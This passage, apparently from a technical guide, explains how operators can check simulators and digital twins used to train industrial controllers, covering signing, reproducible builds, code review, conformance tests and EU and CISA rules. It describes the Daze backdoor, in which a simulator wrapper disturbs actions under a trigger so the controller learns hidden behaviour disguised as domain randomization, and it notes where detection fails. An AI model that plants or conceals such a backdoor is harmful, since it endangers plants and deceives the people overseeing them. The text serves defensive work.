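Wolf and colleagues built a prototype of the container and tested it on an intact FMU, a damaged one and one that they had altered along with its hash. It accepted only the intact one. The protection ends as soon as a tool takes the FMU out of the container, so an altered copy in the customer's own model library could go unnoticed. They advise checking the signature immediately before each run. Even then, this check doesn't cover changes in the computer's memory, where fast16 worked.

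The usual check on an FMU is much weaker. Catena-X's *CX-0102 Functional Mock Up*, a standard from a data-sharing network for the car industry, refers companies to an online tool that examines an FMU's description, including its variable names, units and starting values. The tool doesn't check the compiled libraries, the source code or any extra files. An FMU could therefore pass with b = 1 in its description and b = 0.48 in its compiled library.

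Signing is also harder when a twin changes by itself. Kulik and colleagues describe the twin of a small incubator, a styrofoam box with a heater. When someone opens the lid, the software searches for new model parameters and derives new control settings from them. The twin keeps these parameters in a database, so a signature on the model file wouldn't cover them. For the tank, the program that re-estimates b every night could sign each new value, and the engineers could reject any change of more than 2% in one night. But b could still fall from 1 to 0.48 in 37 nights, so they would also need to limit b to a fixed range.

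A version-control system such as Git records who changed a file, when and why. Wolf and colleagues point out that anyone who can rewrite this history can insert a tampered FMU unnoticed. Engineers can guard against this by regularly copying the latest hash to a place where the repository's maintainers can't write. The record then reliably shows the order of changes, but someone still has to check whether the stated reasons are true, for example by comparing the entry "new valve, b = 0.48" with the valve's data sheet.

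A useful provenance record for a trained controller also lists the hashes of the simulator, wrappers, reward code and settings used to train it, along with the random seeds and the version of every library. The person who ran the training can sign this list together with the controller's hash.

### Rebuilding a compiled model

A reproducible build lets a customer check which source code a compiled library came from, which a signature alone doesn't show. The vendor supplies the source code, the exact compiler version and the build settings, and arranges the build so that anyone who repeats it gets an identical file. If the customer's result has the same hash as the delivered library, the library matches the source code. Someone still has to check that code for tampering, and a tampered compiler could put the same alteration into both builds.

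Two FMUs built from the same source can have different hashes even though they compute the same levels. Some compilers write the date or a folder name into the library, and a zip archive stores a timestamp for each file. Engineers can reduce the problem by unpacking both archives and comparing the files one by one.

If AEMO can recompile an RMS model and uses its own copy, the vendor's compiled version doesn't need to match the source code, because an alteration in the vendor's version won't affect AEMO's simulations.

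A vendor that won't give customers its source code may agree to escrow, in which a third party keeps the code and releases it under agreed conditions, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. Escrow would help with older power plants whose manufacturers no longer support their models. Escrow alone doesn't verify the delivered library, because the deposited code may be different. The contract can require the escrow agent to build each release from the deposited code and tell the customer whether its hash matches the delivered library's, without disclosing the code.

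Customers of a cloud training service can save the controller partway through training, repeat a short stretch of it on their own computer and compare the results. Rounding differences between processors often prevent an exact match, so this comparison would expose a service that ran very different code but could miss a small change to the code.

### Reading the code

The advice from Rathbun and colleagues to use simulators with readable code rules out closed commercial ones, however good the vendor's reputation.

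Checking only the physics would miss Daze, which leaves the physics correct. Its published version is a short wrapper around an unmodified simulator. Reviewers can learn more by following the valve action u from the controller to the equation and listing every line that can change it. Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, can help produce that list. In the tank's environment, a reviewer would expect a line that keeps u between −3 and 3. A line that sometimes replaces u with a random number would need an explanation, as would code that adds something to the observations or checks whether training is under way.

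Simulator code that disturbs actions or observations may have a good explanation, since domain randomization does this too. Code review also can't show whether a parameter is right, because b = 0.48 and b = 1 are both valid code.

If a library has no published hash, Kulik and colleagues recommend reviewing it when it first enters the project and computing a hash then. Engineers don't have to repeat this thorough, time-consuming review for later copies with the same hash. Some companies run models that nobody can read in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the model can do to the computer. Wolf and colleagues consider this a last resort because sandboxes have bugs of their own. A sandbox also wouldn't stop a model from returning false water levels.

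### Testing the simulator in training mode

Engineers who can't read the code can still test what it does. A conformance test checks whether the simulator executes the action it receives, and whether the complete training environment gives the same results as the physics model alone. For the tank, the steps are:

1. Record every observation, every action and the observation that follows, at the point where the learning algorithm exchanges them with the environment. The operator's own software should do the recording.
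2. Use the exact training configuration, with the same wrappers, settings and learning algorithm. Recording the real training run is best.
3. For each row, calculate x + u and compare it with the recorded next error. If the physics are too complicated for a formula, run the physics model without wrappers from the same state.
4. List every row that doesn't match.

A Daze simulator would leave clear traces in this record. Suppose the level is on target. If the simulator cancels an action of +3, the next error is 0 instead of 3, and if it replaces an action of 0 with a random one, the level changes. In the published version, a canceled action also doesn't advance the simulation, so the simulated clock falls behind the number of actions sent.

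A small number of recorded steps is enough to catch such interference. In the Hopper task, the controller was dazed in 0.3% of training steps. If the recorded steps are independent, the chance that 1,000 of them include no dazed step is about 5% (0.997^1,000). The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| Share of steps with interference | Chance that 1,000 steps include none | Steps needed for a 95% chance of recording one |
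|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (dazed steps in Intersection) | Practically zero | 130 |
| 0.3% (dazed steps in Hopper) | 5% | 1,000 |
| 0.12% (dazed steps in Q*bert) | 30% | 2,500 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 30,000 |

These figures leave out the canceled actions, and counting them would make Daze easier to catch. But the figures also assume that steps are independent, and dazed steps can come in streaks. If each streak lasted eight steps and the overall share was still 0.3%, a block of 1,000 consecutive steps would miss every streak about 69% of the time. The engineers would need a block of about 8,000 steps, or 1,000 steps scattered over the whole training run. Dazed steps also become rarer as the controller learns to obey the trigger, so the record should include the start of training. The easiest solution is to record every step. Storing the tank's three numbers for two million steps, the length of the MuJoCo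 training runs, would take only about 48 megabytes.

Recognizing the interference is much harder than recording it. Suppose the engineers use domain randomization that makes the valve stick in 1% of steps, to prepare the controller for a worn valve. Over two million steps, the randomization would cause about 20,000 rows not to match, and interference at the Hopper rate would add about 6,000 more. Rathbun and colleagues warn that many of Daze's changes resemble ordinary domain randomization, and that an attacker could use this resemblance as cover.

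The operator can make tampering easier to distinguish from deliberate randomization by keeping the randomization in its own code. If that code logs each random change, the engineers can account for all 20,000 stuck-valve steps, and any other mismatch needs an explanation. This works only if the engineers can switch off the randomization built into the supplier's simulator.

Engineers can also check whether the disturbances depend on what the controller does. Under ordinary randomization, the valve sticks equally often whatever action the controller chooses, but in a Daze simulator the disturbance depends on whether the controller chose the target action when the trigger was present. Rathbun and colleagues suggest looking for such correlations but expect this to be difficult without many false alarms. If engineers tested all 15,625 combinations of readings from the earlier six-measurement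 example, about 42 would differ from the average by more than three standard errors by chance, even in an untampered simulator. No published study appears to measure how well such a test detects Daze.

A conformance test also can't detect a false value in the physics model. If b is 0.48 in both the model and the complete environment, the two agree, and only plant measurements or the valve's data sheet can expose the error.

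### Which formats allow these checks?

| Format | Signing | Rebuilding from source | Reading the code | Replaying single steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMU | Possible as an addition to the standard | Only if the exporter supplies the source | Only if the exporter supplies the source | Easiest if the FMU can save and restore its state, which is optional |
| Grid model in a DLL | Windows supports signed libraries | Only for those who hold the source, such as AEMO for RMS models | Usually not | Often difficult, because the tools run whole events |
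| Modelica text | Through signed changes in version control | Yes, with the same tool version | Yes, unless the vendor encrypts it | Usually, by setting the starting values |
| Process simulator project | With a separate signature file | No, because the vendor keeps the program's source | Parameters only | Usually, by setting the starting conditions |
| Python environment | With package hashes or signatures | Rarely needed, because Python runs from source | Yes, except for compiled parts | If the environment has a function for setting the state |

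Any format allows an operator to record a training run, because the recording happens outside the model.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) offers voluntary guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with eight partner agencies, together representing seven countries. It covers what operators of critical infrastructure should do themselves and what they should demand from vendors.

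Vendors should state in their contracts which AI features a product contains. They should provide a software bill of materials (a list of the product's software components) and explain where its AI models come from and where they run. They should notify customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The operator should be able to switch AI features off.

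Operators should test an AI system outside production first, then on more realistic equipment, including hardware in the loop. They should keep an inventory of AI components, log their inputs and outputs, set limits for safe behavior and be able to return to conventional or manual control. These measures could limit the damage from a poisoned controller and help investigators afterward, even if nobody suspected the simulator.

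But the guidance discusses simulation only as a place to validate AI models before deployment. It doesn't mention digital twins or reward functions, and its closest advice is to protect operational data from poisoning and from dependence on synthetic data.

A software bill of materials lists what is in the delivered controller, so it needn't include the simulator used in training. CISA says that the minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software. Operators can close this gap by asking in the contract for the names, versions and hashes of everything used in training. They can also extend the vendor's duty of notification to errors found later in the simulator or reward code.

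### Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act cover simulators?

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software products that can exchange data with a device or network. The European Commission adopted guidance on it in July 2026. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the Act covers software that users install and run on their own systems, but generally not software that they only access remotely. For example, according to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, a phone app is covered, but a web application used only through a browser usually isn't.

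Neither summary discusses simulation software, so these are inferences from the Act's general rules. The Act probably covers a process simulator that a company sells for installation in the EU and that reads plant data over a network. It probably doesn't cover a cloud training service that customers only access remotely. Free open-source environments are mostly outside its main requirements, though an organization that maintains one may have lighter duties as a "steward".

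Models that companies sell as files are harder to classify. A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* counts commercially supplied code as software whether or not it is compiled, even if a company sends it as a text file. That would include the code in an FMU. For the Act to apply, however, the product must also have a data connection to a device or network, and an FMU may only pass numbers to the program that loads it. A parameter file containing only b isn't computer code.

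A company that sells learned controllers must check the components it builds into them. This duty may not cover the training simulator, because the simulator is not built into the controller. It can be missing from a bill of materials for the same reason.

Most of the Act's requirements, including a cybersecurity risk assessment and normally at least five years of vulnerability handling, apply from December 11, 2027. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on September 11, 2026, and also covers products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026). A simulator vendor that discovered an intruder had altered its product would probably have to report it. But these duties concern cybersecurity rather than model accuracy, so a vendor could meet all of them and still supply a simulator with the wrong valve gain.

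### Where to start with limited staff

An operator with only one or two engineers for this work can't do everything, so it makes sense to start by saving records that nobody can recreate later, then move to the checks that find the most problems for the least work.

1. Save and hash the simulator, wrappers, reward code, settings, seeds and library versions behind the current controller. Keep the copy where the people who train controllers can't change it. If a supplier did the training, ask for the same records.
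2. Record the next training run in full and investigate the rows that the physics and the logged randomization can't explain.
3. Compare the most important parameters with data sheets and plant records, starting with the plant's unusual days.
4. Read the wrappers and the reward code, which are usually much shorter than the simulator, and score a few rare situations by hand.
5. Run the controller in a simple model written by someone who hasn't seen the twin.
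6. Ask for signatures, training records and either source code or escrow with a test build when the supplier's contract comes up for renewal.
7. Pay for a full code review or reproducible builds only where a bad controller could do serious harm despite the plant's independent safety systems.

If the supplier refuses to share anything about the training, the operator can still run the controller in a simple model, keep the independent safety systems and introduce the controller in stages. The refusal is also a reason to set tighter limits on what the controller may do.
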